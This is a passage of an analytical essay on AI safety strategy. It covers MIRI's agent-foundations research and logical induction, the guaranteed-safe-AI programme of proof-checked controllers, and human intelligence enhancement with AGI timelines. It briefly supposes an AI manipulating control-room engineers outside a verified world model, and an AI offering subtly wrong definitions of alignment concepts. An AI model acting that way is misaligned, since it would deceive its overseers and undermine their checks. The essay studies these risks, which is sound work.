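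Whether someone thinks founding these companies was a good bet therefore depends largely on what they think would have happened if Google had stayed far ahead. If they think a Google monopoly would almost certainly have ended in catastrophe, they can accept a good deal of racing in exchange for a small chance of avoiding it. Others think a monopoly would have been slow, cautious and fairly easy to regulate, with one company to inspect instead of six. They will conclude that the founders took away several years that alignment researchers and governments could have used.

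## Long-shot theoretical research on alignment

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argued about who should build AGI. Researchers at MIRI thought the builder's good intentions would make little difference, because nobody understood goal-directed reasoning well enough to give a chosen aim to a machine far smarter than people. From 2013 they tried to develop that understanding mathematically. By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought its main project was moving too slowly.

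### Why pessimists turned to theory

Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, compares the process to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced minds that like ice cream and invented birth control. He thinks people could likewise reach AGI by trial and error, but that to aim an AGI at a chosen task they would need precise versions of ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming". He admits that he can't explain these ideas without slipping into nonsense.

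If he is right, making today's systems more reliable does not help much, because an AGI that works on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. A pessimist who believes this will prefer research that could solve the problem, even if it will probably fail, and will see little value in more predictable work that would leave the problem unsolved.

MIRI's version of this research is called agent foundations. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) starts from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligence would by default have reason to take the resources people are using. The research itself is more abstract and concerns the difficulties a real agent faces. Such an agent is part of the world it reasons about and much smaller than that world, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. A chess or Go program,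 by contrast, chooses moves in a small world whose rules separate the player from the board.

One problem on the agenda concerns an AI that could build a more capable successor. To do so safely, it would have to trust the successor's conclusions before it could check them. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that acted only on proofs would therefore struggle to trust a successor that reasoned exactly as it did.

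Soares called MIRI's aim in studying such puzzles "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, an ordinary mathematics student today makes better sense of infinity than the best mathematicians of 1700 did, because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts. MIRI did not expect the answers to the puzzles to be blueprints for a safe machine. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, said that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would seem to her "mostly inane".

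Soares's favourite precedent is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with observations and intuitions, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. This is a good example of deconfusion but a discouraging one for researchers who have little time, since about thirty years separated Faraday's discovery of induction from Maxwell's mature theory. In 2018 Soares still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI, so the institute did not yet regard its research as a desperate gamble.

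### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known theorem concerns uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats this uncertainty as a problem that ordinary probability theory cannot handle. For example, someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but the standard rules forbid this. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

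No real reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. An AI considering a change to its own program could not work out everything the new program would do, so it would have to estimate.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe good estimates by imagining a stock market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every mathematical sentence φ. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences.

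Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can work out in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth and falsehood that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

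Suppose the price of an unproven conjecture keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader who repeatedly buys one share at 40 cents and sells it at 60 makes 20 cents each time and never risks more than her first 40 cents. If the swings went on forever, her winnings would grow without limit. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to the conjecture must therefore converge.

Or suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. A trader sells one share, waits for the theorem prover to settle the question, and then sells the next. About one digit in ten is a 7, so she collects 20 cents per share and pays out 10 on average. After a thousand bets she is about $100 ahead. The reasoner can stop her only by lowering the price to around 10 cents, the sensible probability.

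Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. The program considers a growing list of traders, limits each to a budget, and sets prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists twelve properties that good reasoning about mathematics should have, most of which earlier writers had proposed. The researchers designed the program to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and quick traders cannot exploit it. The other ten followed, including consistent beliefs in the long run and a tendency to trust future judgements more than present ones. Because one simple condition leads to so many of these properties, it has probably captured something real about reasoning.

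The result is far from a method for aligning AI. The criterion rules out only unlimited winnings, so a reasoner could lose money every day for a million days and still satisfy it. The program also uses resources inefficiently and has no way to choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Logical induction is a method for forming beliefs, so even a fast version would leave unsolved most of the alignment problem, which concerns aims. A machine with excellent mathematical judgement could use that judgement for any purpose. The theorem also does not apply to a trained neural network, whose developers did not choose how it reasons.

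Logical induction excited Soares because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. By that standard it succeeded, but outsiders find the standard hard to apply. One reader of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy complained that in twenty years the institute had produced no major confirmed predictions and no important practical insights into AI. Logical induction answers a real question, but it isn't the kind of prediction or practical insight that reader wanted.

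### The undisclosed programme and the turn to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research, which it explained publicly in 2018 without giving technical details. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent with a method that was just as widely applicable but transparent from the start. The researchers tested their intuitions by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, though Soares warned that their programs would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

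In the same announcement, MIRI said that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep those results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected publication to make AI safer in some specific way.

Two years later Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, chosen too hard a field or started from a flawed theory. The work was also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of the staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project. After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals.

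This report mainly concerned the newer, undisclosed programme, though people sometimes take it as an admission that agent foundations had failed. MIRI was still publishing theory in 2020, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner has considered. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it.

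The larger change came in 2023. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research, and that it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also reacted to warnings about extinction more reasonably than MIRI's leaders expected. Most of MIRI's researchers answered an internal poll that autumn, and their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

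The update calls policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but rates every other plan lower. One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, recorded her dissent. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. MIRI did not give up on theory entirely. In its newsletter, it argued for holding back frontier AI long enough for the world to find a realistic path forward, and a long halt would give theorists the time they had lacked.

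### Guaranteed safe AI

A different group of researchers hopes to prove that an AI's behaviour is safe without first explaining how it thinks. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out a three-part programme for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is correct, the AI will meet the specification or its chance of failing is below some limit.

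For example, an AI might balance supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid. The world model would describe how power stations, cables and customers respond to the AI's instructions. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz with a probability of at least 99.999%. The AI would have to supply a proof that each new control plan met the specification. If the verifier rejected the proof, a simpler, well-understood controller would take over.

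This arrangement does not require trusting the AI. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is routine, and a correct checker will reject a false proof even if the prover is dishonest. The research can also succeed in stages, whereas MIRI's theorists had no intermediate product to sell or test. A guarantee for the grid would be useful even if nobody ever managed one for a general-purpose assistant.

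The guarantee is only as good as the other two parts. If the model of the grid leaves out the engineers in the control room, a proof about frequency does not rule out the AI manipulating them. This problem grows as the AI's task becomes more general. For a system that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to include human psychology and politics, and somebody would have to define "harm" mathematically. The programme would then face much the same confusion that MIRI set out to clear up.

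The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research that may well fail, backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by Dalrymple. Under ARIA's original 2024 plan, some teams would build tools for writing world models and specifications, others would train AI to use them, and others would try the method in practical fields such as energy. As of 2026, nobody has produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI. The original plan did not require one, because ARIA aimed to show first that the method works in limited settings.

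### What AI mathematicians change

By 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems at research level, and writing many of the proofs in a form that a computer could check. This helps the guaranteed safe programme, which needs more proofs than any human team could write. It makes verification easier and leaves the world model and the specification as the main obstacles.

Agent foundations gains less from an AI that proves theorems, because somebody has to state the theorems first. Soares wrote in 2018 that precisely naming a problem is half the battle, and that nobody could yet name the alignment problem precisely. For logical induction, the inventive step was to think of the market and the traders, and much of the rest was proof. A present-day system might have shortened the proof work by months, but it is less clear that it would have had the initial idea.

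AI systems may also learn to suggest good definitions. People would then have to judge whether a proposed definition of, say, "aiming" matched what they meant, which no proof checker can do. A system with aims of its own could offer a definition that was subtly wrong. An AI able to do original research on alignment could probably also do original research on making AI more powerful, so theorists have less time as their tools improve. The new mathematics has made them somewhat more likely to find a solution in a given amount of time, but it has probably also shortened the time they have.

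### Faster AI, closed doors and misplaced talent

A theory good enough to align AI might also make AI easier to build. MIRI took this danger seriously, and Soares illustrated it with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. It protects against rounding errors but does not make computers any faster, so its discoverer can safely share it. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the invention of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two a new insight into alignment would resemble.

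He also noted that the danger shrinks if deep learning is already close to AGI, because a new theory would then have little time to affect how people build it. No public evidence so far shows that agent foundations has sped up AI, and Soares observed that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction. The stronger complaint that MIRI accelerated AI concerns the people it brought together, such as Hassabis and Thiel, rather than its theorems.

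MIRI used secrecy to guard against this danger, and the drawbacks of secrecy are better documented because the institute listed them in advance. It expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit and judge researchers, get corrections from outsiders and show donors what they were funding. Its researchers also reported a benefit, which was that they thought more freely in private because they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. That benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the people who chose the policy.

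One of the harms was slow to appear. By December 2020, donors had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, and it did not hold a formal winter fundraiser. The harm to other researchers is easier to see, because they cannot examine the failed project. Another team could try the same idea without knowing that it had failed, or why. Outside critics might have rescued the project or persuaded MIRI to end it a year earlier, but nobody can now establish whether they would have.

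Theoretical research might also take talented people away from work with better odds. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and from 2018 it tried to hire excellent engineers as well as mathematicians with unusual tastes. Many of those engineers could have worked on other safety projects, but hiring a mathematician who would otherwise have studied pure logic takes nobody away from the field. MIRI also did not accept that other approaches had better odds.

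A second commenter on MIRI's communications strategy made this criticism more pointedly, saying that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to program an AI that would then improve itself, and had dismissed neural networks. If so, gifted people may have spent years preparing for a kind of AI that nobody built. Defenders can answer that a theory of agency should hold however developers build the agent. But a theory that general may be of very little use to people who train neural networks.

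### Safety that lets AI climb higher

Suppose that theorists succeed in part and produce methods that keep AI safe up to a point. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, give a reason to think this could be worse than no success at all. They ask the reader to picture a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her to climb higher first, so a friend should refuse. Their argument about AI has the same form:

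1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result for the world.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make matters worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, like other philosophical arguments that seem sound but reach a highly implausible conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

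Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimist's view that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and because near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, which destruction does not. They add that even if protective and harmful abilities grew at the same rate, the harmful ones would sometimes get briefly ahead, and one such moment could be enough for catastrophe. Formal proofs seem to offer the finer control, but fallible people still have to write the world model and the specification.

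Removing the certainty from the first premise is not enough to defeat the argument. In an invented example, AI without a safety measure fails early and kills 20,000 people. With the measure, there is a 10% chance that AI never fails and a 90% chance that it fails later and kills a million. The measure still raises expected deaths from 20,000 to 900,000.

The second premise is weaker because it ignores what happens after the first failure. A climber who falls from four feet may go home, but AI developers would still have their chips and algorithms after an early disaster and could carry on. Let c be the chance that they do and that a later failure then kills a million people. Without the measure, expected deaths are 20,000 + c × 1,000,000. This is lower than 900,000 only if c is below 88%, so withholding the measure saves lives only if the small disaster has more than a 12% chance of stopping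 the developers for good.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that if their reasoning holds for one climb, it holds for every climb. That would be true if each fall put the climber back on the ground, but AI developers do not lose what they know when a system fails. Cappelen and colleagues partly concede the point with their own example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Nobody should let the village be destroyed just to make the first attack smaller. They reply that the later attacks may not be certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to defend itself.

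The disagreement is therefore about whether early disasters make people stop. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a company may stop after an incident but start again within weeks. Nobody died in those incidents, so they are weak evidence about how the world would react to 10,000 deaths.

One argument is that safety research can backfire by letting companies release more powerful systems, which then fail in worse ways. This argument hardly applies to logical induction, since it doesn't help any company release such a system. It applies more to guaranteed safe AI. A regulator who had seen ten years of flawless proofs about electricity grids might accept a proof about a far more general system whose world model was missing something important. The closest documented case comes from practical safety research. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback, which later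 made ChatGPT helpful enough to attract a huge number of users. So safety work can speed up deployment, but it is still conjecture that this will lead to a worse failure.

### A cheap bet with little time

Theoretical research is much less likely than pivotal acts or AI companies to ruin a world that would otherwise have been safe. Suppose a theoretical programme has a 0.1% chance of rescuing a lost world and a 0.01% chance of ruining a safe one. Under the break-even model from the first section, it improves the odds for anyone who puts the baseline chance of a safe outcome below about 91%. So people need not be pessimists to support it, provided the money and people would not do more good elsewhere.

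The programme is also easy to end. MIRI's leaders lost hope in their project and moved on, and no rival took it over or investors insisted that it continue, whereas nobody could now undo the founding of OpenAI. Publication, however, is irreversible once others have read the ideas. By keeping its work secret, MIRI could still choose whether to publish it, but lost outside criticism. A compromise would be to publish accounts of abandoned work after some years, when the ideas are less likely to help anyone build AI and other theorists could still learn from the mistakes.

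None of this makes researchers more likely to find the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have come to doubt that people can currently find it. According to the 2024 strategy update, both believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather make people smarter first, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave the theory to those smarter people.

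## Crash programmes to raise human intelligence

Human intelligence amplification means using biology or technology to make people substantially better at thinking. Its supporters in AI safety mostly hope to do this through genetics. That takes a generation, so the plan depends on AGI arriving later than many pessimists expect.

### The case for enhancement

The main argument for these programmes appears in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It first claims that alignment is probably solvable in principle, but far beyond what today's researchers could solve "on the first critical try". That try is the first time somebody runs an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, when a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The page then argues that researchers a step or two beyond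 Einstein might notice their own blind spots and find a theory that works the first time.

Enhanced people would also be easier to trust than an equally capable AI whose motives nobody chose or can read, because humans come "pre-aligned". They share basic motives, other people can usually follow their reasoning, and there is some chance of telling the kind ones from the sociopaths. They could still be dangerous, since history's tyrants had human motives too.

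Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, now works on human intelligence enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under the name tsvibt, he argues that greater human intelligence should help AI safety more than it helps reckless AI development, because people who want a safe superintelligence have to get it right by thinking, while people who merely want a powerful AI can keep trying and learn from each failure.

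He also applies the "reversal test", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise, by asking whether the danger from AI would fall if everyone became less intelligent. If not, the present level of intelligence could be the best one only by coincidence, so raising it should probably help. Benson-Tilsen admits this is not a proof. One gap is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a fast change in either direction might do harm.

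The argument assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of insight. If the main obstacle is instead that companies compete and governments act slowly, cleverer researchers may find a solution that nobody uses. Supporters reply that designing a treaty or changing a social norm is also a hard intellectual problem. They add that if human scientists were curing diseases quickly, there would be less excuse for gambling on AI to do it. Benson-Tilsen guesses that this last effect is not very large, because many AI developers want money or status and would find another excuse.

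### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A company then reads each embryo's DNA and ranks the embryos by a polygenic score, and the parents choose which to transfer.

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To build a polygenic score, researchers compare the DNA of very many people with their results on cognitive tests. They give each variant a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights of the variants she carries.

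A polygenic score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing an embryo. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide more books and better schools. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, and which variants each inherits is random, so differences between siblings give a better idea of what the variants themselves do. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* points out that this distinction matters little for many uses of the scores, but that embryo selection depends on prediction within families.

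*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) uses data from 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 pairs of American children. It estimates that a difference of one standard deviation in polygenic score between siblings goes with a difference of about 0.448 standard deviations in general ability, after correcting for the imprecision of short tests.

That is enough to work out what a couple with ten embryos could expect. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Siblings vary less than strangers, with about half the variance in the score, so their standard deviation is √½, or 0.71, of the population's. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is therefore

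1.54 × 0.71 × 0.448 × 15 ≈ 7.3 IQ points

Five embryos would give 5.5 points, a hundred 11.9, and a thousand only 15.4. An IVF cycle produces few embryos, and some do not survive transfer. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* gives this as the reason for interest in making eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give parents far more embryos to choose from.

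The estimated gain of 7.3 points may be too high. Without the correction for imprecise tests, the British figure is 0.355 and the gain falls to 5.8 points. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop in accuracy within families in a different sample. The sibling pairs all had European ancestry, and such scores usually predict less accurately for other groups. The score is a commercial product, and RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, a post about the study, connects it with Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. The journal allowed the researchers to keep the algorithm secret, although one of the three reviewers wanted the paper rejected unless they disclosed it. The researchers report that a score built from public data supports the same general conclusions, but outsiders cannot check the headline accuracy.

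*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* concludes that selecting embryos for a trait like intelligence has limited use. That seems right for any one family, but across a large population a small shift matters more at the extremes. A gain of 7.3 IQ points would make a child of average parents three or four times as likely to have an IQ above 145, though it would still not produce anyone much more intelligent than Einstein.

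### Stronger reprogenetics

Benson-Tilsen is more ambitious. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he aims for many people to have cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the average, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He thinks going further would be an unnecessary risk.

His preferred route is reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. Embryo selection is a weak form of it, because parents choose once from a small number of embryos. Stronger methods would repeat the choice in the laboratory before there is an embryo to transfer. Iterated meiotic selection would put cells through many rounds of the division that shuffles chromosomes, keeping the best-scoring cells after each round. Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes.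 Iterated gene editing would change many variants in a line of stem cells, a few at a time.

Benson-Tilsen calculates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a genome's polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 for choosing the best of ten embryos. He assumes the score explains one-ninth of the variation in IQ. The correlation between the score and IQ is then the square root of one-ninth, or one-third, so a gain of ten standard deviations in the score would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

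This is less than half the way from average to his own goal, so he would need exceptional parents, better scores or a lot of luck. It also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up in genomes unlike any that researchers have studied. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's later *FAQ* (2026) called this assumption a grave error, because the evidence covers small differences between ordinary people and side effects could take decades to appear. The objection is much stronger against a 50-point gain than against a seven-point gain, which is within the range of natural differences between siblings.

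The main practical obstacle, according to Benson-Tilsen, is epigenetic. Chemical marks on DNA help control which genes are active, and the body resets them as it makes eggs and sperm. A cell grown in a laboratory can have the desired genes but the wrong marks, and an embryo made from it may not develop properly. Japanese scientists bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs in 2016, but Benson-Tilsen says the problem is unsolved in humans.

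### Editing or wiring adult brains

Adults could start work on alignment much sooner than children, and they can consent. One proposal is to edit genetic variants linked to high intelligence into a living person's brain cells. The reading list for *If Anyone Builds It* includes a 2023 analysis by Denecke and Korpan, who argue that this might significantly raise an adult's intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing machinery would have to cross the skull and the blood-brain barrier and reach an enormous number of cells, and it can damage the DNA it edits. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood, so changing them in an adult may achieve little. He knows of no method for adults that people could use soon and have strong reason to think would work.

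Brain interfaces read and write electrical signals through implanted electrodes. Current implants can help paralysed patients control a computer, but they are far from making a healthy person cleverer. Nobody knows what signals a computer should send into a brain to improve its reasoning. Benson-Tilsen therefore prefers the idea of linking brain tissue to other brain tissue, hoping that neurons would learn to use the new connections. White matter, the brain's long-range wiring, fills about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that fast communication between distant regions is important for thought.

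He thinks extra links within one brain would need more than a million connections to make a major difference, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, so somebody could try it sooner, but it is unclear whether two linked philosophers would think any better than two who talk. (He rejects uploads, another route to enhanced minds, mainly because he considers them too dangerous.)

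### A child born in 2029

A child born in 2029 after embryo selection who starts research at 22 would begin to contribute in 2051. A stronger method would take longer. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) guesses that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years. On that estimate, if work began in 2026, children would be born between about 2032 and 2037 and start research between about 2054 and 2059.

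Forecasts of AGI range from before this child's birth to the end of her education. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60% (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, May 2026). The forecasting site Metaculus, in its list of questions on AGI (July 2026), gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, partly because it requires an AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, in 2047.

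| Forecast | Date | Age of a child born in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Clark: AI builds its successor (60% chance by this date) | End of 2028 | Not yet born |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | 3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | 2047 | 18 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | 2050 | 21 |

The last two rows are more favourable to the plan than they look. The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of them would agree AGI exists before 2100, so a median of 2050 implies very roughly a 40% chance by then. The child would therefore more likely than not start work in time. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

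Benson-Tilsen accepts in his *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he does not think anyone should be confident that it will arrive that soon. He thinks today's systems are skilful mainly where they have many human examples to copy, and are still poor at producing new concepts. Some of the new theorems that AI systems have proved look like evidence against this, though he could answer that mathematics is unusual because developers can train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check.

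His stronger argument is that making the world safe sooner helps even if AGI will probably arrive first. He supposes a fixed chance of AGI each year and compares making the world safe in 40 years with doing so in 50. The benefit is the probability that AGI arrives between those dates. At 5% a year, that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or a reduction in existential risk of about 5 percentage points. The table also shows the results for a 20% annual chance and the probability of reaching 2051 without AGI.

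| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI by 2051 | Benefit of safety in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 7% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01 points |

Raising the chance of human survival by one percentage point is a large benefit from a small field, so the argument works for someone whose estimate is 10%, but at 20% the benefit almost disappears. The figures also hold only if enhanced people are certain to make the world safe once they are ready. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the benefit would be a tenth as large.

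An enforced halt would change these numbers more than any advance in genetics could. If it cut the yearly chance of AGI from 10% to 2%, the chance of reaching 2051 without AGI would rise from 7% to 60%. Benson-Tilsen thinks a halt also needs enhancement. Governments might be able to stop huge training runs, but he doubts that they could stop theorists from slowly working out how to build AGI on ordinary computers, so the extra years would be wasted unless somebody used them to make progress on a lasting solution.

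### Why short timelines favour riskier methods

Someone who expects AGI in 2032 has no time to wait for enhanced children to grow up. If she still believes that only smarter people can solve alignment, she has to enhance adults, and quickly. She may also think the usual medical precautions make little sense, because a volunteer who expects to die in 2032 anyway has less to lose from risky brain surgery in 2028 than one who expects to reach old age. A losing basketball team takes longer shots for the same reason. But if the forecast is wrong, the surgery may damage the brain of a volunteer who could have lived to old age in good health.

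Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to enhance adults if it had the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without that scale, he doubts that adult methods would be faster. Geneticists can learn from billions of people, but a researcher who alters an adult's brain might wait a year for a single result. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but they reveal little about whether it improves human reasoning. There is also no obvious market to pay for the research, whereas many parents want to protect their children from disease, which would take much the same technology as raising their intelligence. He therefore expects adult enhancement to take decades as well. If he is right, people with short timelines who choose adult enhancement would accept greater medical risk for little extra speed.

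### A small field with some new money

In 2026 Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, offered money for human enhancement through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund planned a round of $2–4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", out of an estimated $20–40 million across all its rounds that year. Its organisers present enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI. They invited companies and charities to propose technical research, as well as philosophical work on how people should use the results.

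Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November 2026. The awards were still pending in early October. Even at $4 million, the round would be one-fiftieth of the lowest guess for the cost of strong reprogenetics.

Benson-Tilsen is one of the people recommending grants, but he does not make the final decision. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he asks for detailed plans that identify the real bottlenecks, and he prefers reprogenetics. He is sceptical of adult gene editing and brain interfaces but open to persuasion. He says that a project that ignored ethics and public policy would be a defection against society and would probably fail for lack of support.

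He has a stake in the field through his own project, which Manifund, a website where donors can support projects, lists as "accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses". Supporters organised conferences on reproductive technology in Berkeley in June 2025 and June 2026. Commercial activity is larger. Investors have put tens of millions of dollars into embryo-screening companies, and Herasight and its rival Nucleus Genomics test embryos for intelligence. These companies serve parents, whose children may not take an interest in AI.

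### Enhanced people might speed up AI

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, by enhancement's leading advocate, Benson-Tilsen, is the most thorough list of ways that enhancement could increase the danger. He wrote it to try to argue against his own position, and warns that he does not believe every point in it.

He observes that money and prestige already draw talented people into AI companies despite years of warnings, and that enhanced children would grow up with the same incentives. Talented people can also contribute more easily to AI development than to alignment. An engineer can test an idea on an existing system and combine it with other ideas. An alignment researcher may have to understand every known obstacle before she can tell where to look for a solution, and she has no superintelligence to test it on. Adding many fairly clever people might therefore speed up AI development a great deal and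 alignment hardly at all.

Even speeding up alignment research as much as AI development would not be enough to solve alignment before AGI arrives. Suppose that at the present pace AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 30, so AGI would still come first, and sooner than it would have otherwise. With a 40-year halt on AI development, the same doubling would produce the solution ten years before the halt ended. The bet therefore looks much better if governments are holding AI back.

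The best reply is that people clever enough to align AI would also see why they should not build it yet. Today an AI developer can dismiss critics as people who do not understand the technology. That would be harder if nearly everyone in a large group of people who were obviously more capable than he is, and knew more about AI, told him to stop. But understanding the danger has not been enough to stop developers so far. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and they continued to build it.

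A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay estimated that about 11 million people had IQs above 145, yet almost none of them were working on the risk from AI. Later estimates were lower, from about one million to 7.5 million, but even if those are right, strategic judgement may have surprisingly little to do with IQ. Someone conceded in reply that this was a good question, and suggested that it made upbringing and the surrounding culture more important.

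Benson-Tilsen also doubts the sincerity of some people who say that enhancement would increase the risk. He argues that if society turns extra intelligence to bad ends, they should be spending their time repairing society. This reply is weak because a critic can show that a plan makes a problem worse without solving the problem herself.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Parents and scientists can select only for what they can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than judgement or patience. Benson-Tilsen compares the result to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength without an adult's self-control, which would be a disaster. Enhanced people might also be overconfident after growing up as the cleverest people they knew, and others might defer to them too readily.

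He replies that wisdom depends partly on thinking well, so greater intelligence should help with it. He also argues that if enhancement were available to everyone, some of the people who benefited would have good judgement and good character. For example, if one exceptional mind in a hundred had the temperament for alignment research, ten thousand exceptional minds would supply a hundred researchers. The other 9,900 would do other work, possibly at AI companies, so this reply does not remove the first objection.

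### Competition between states

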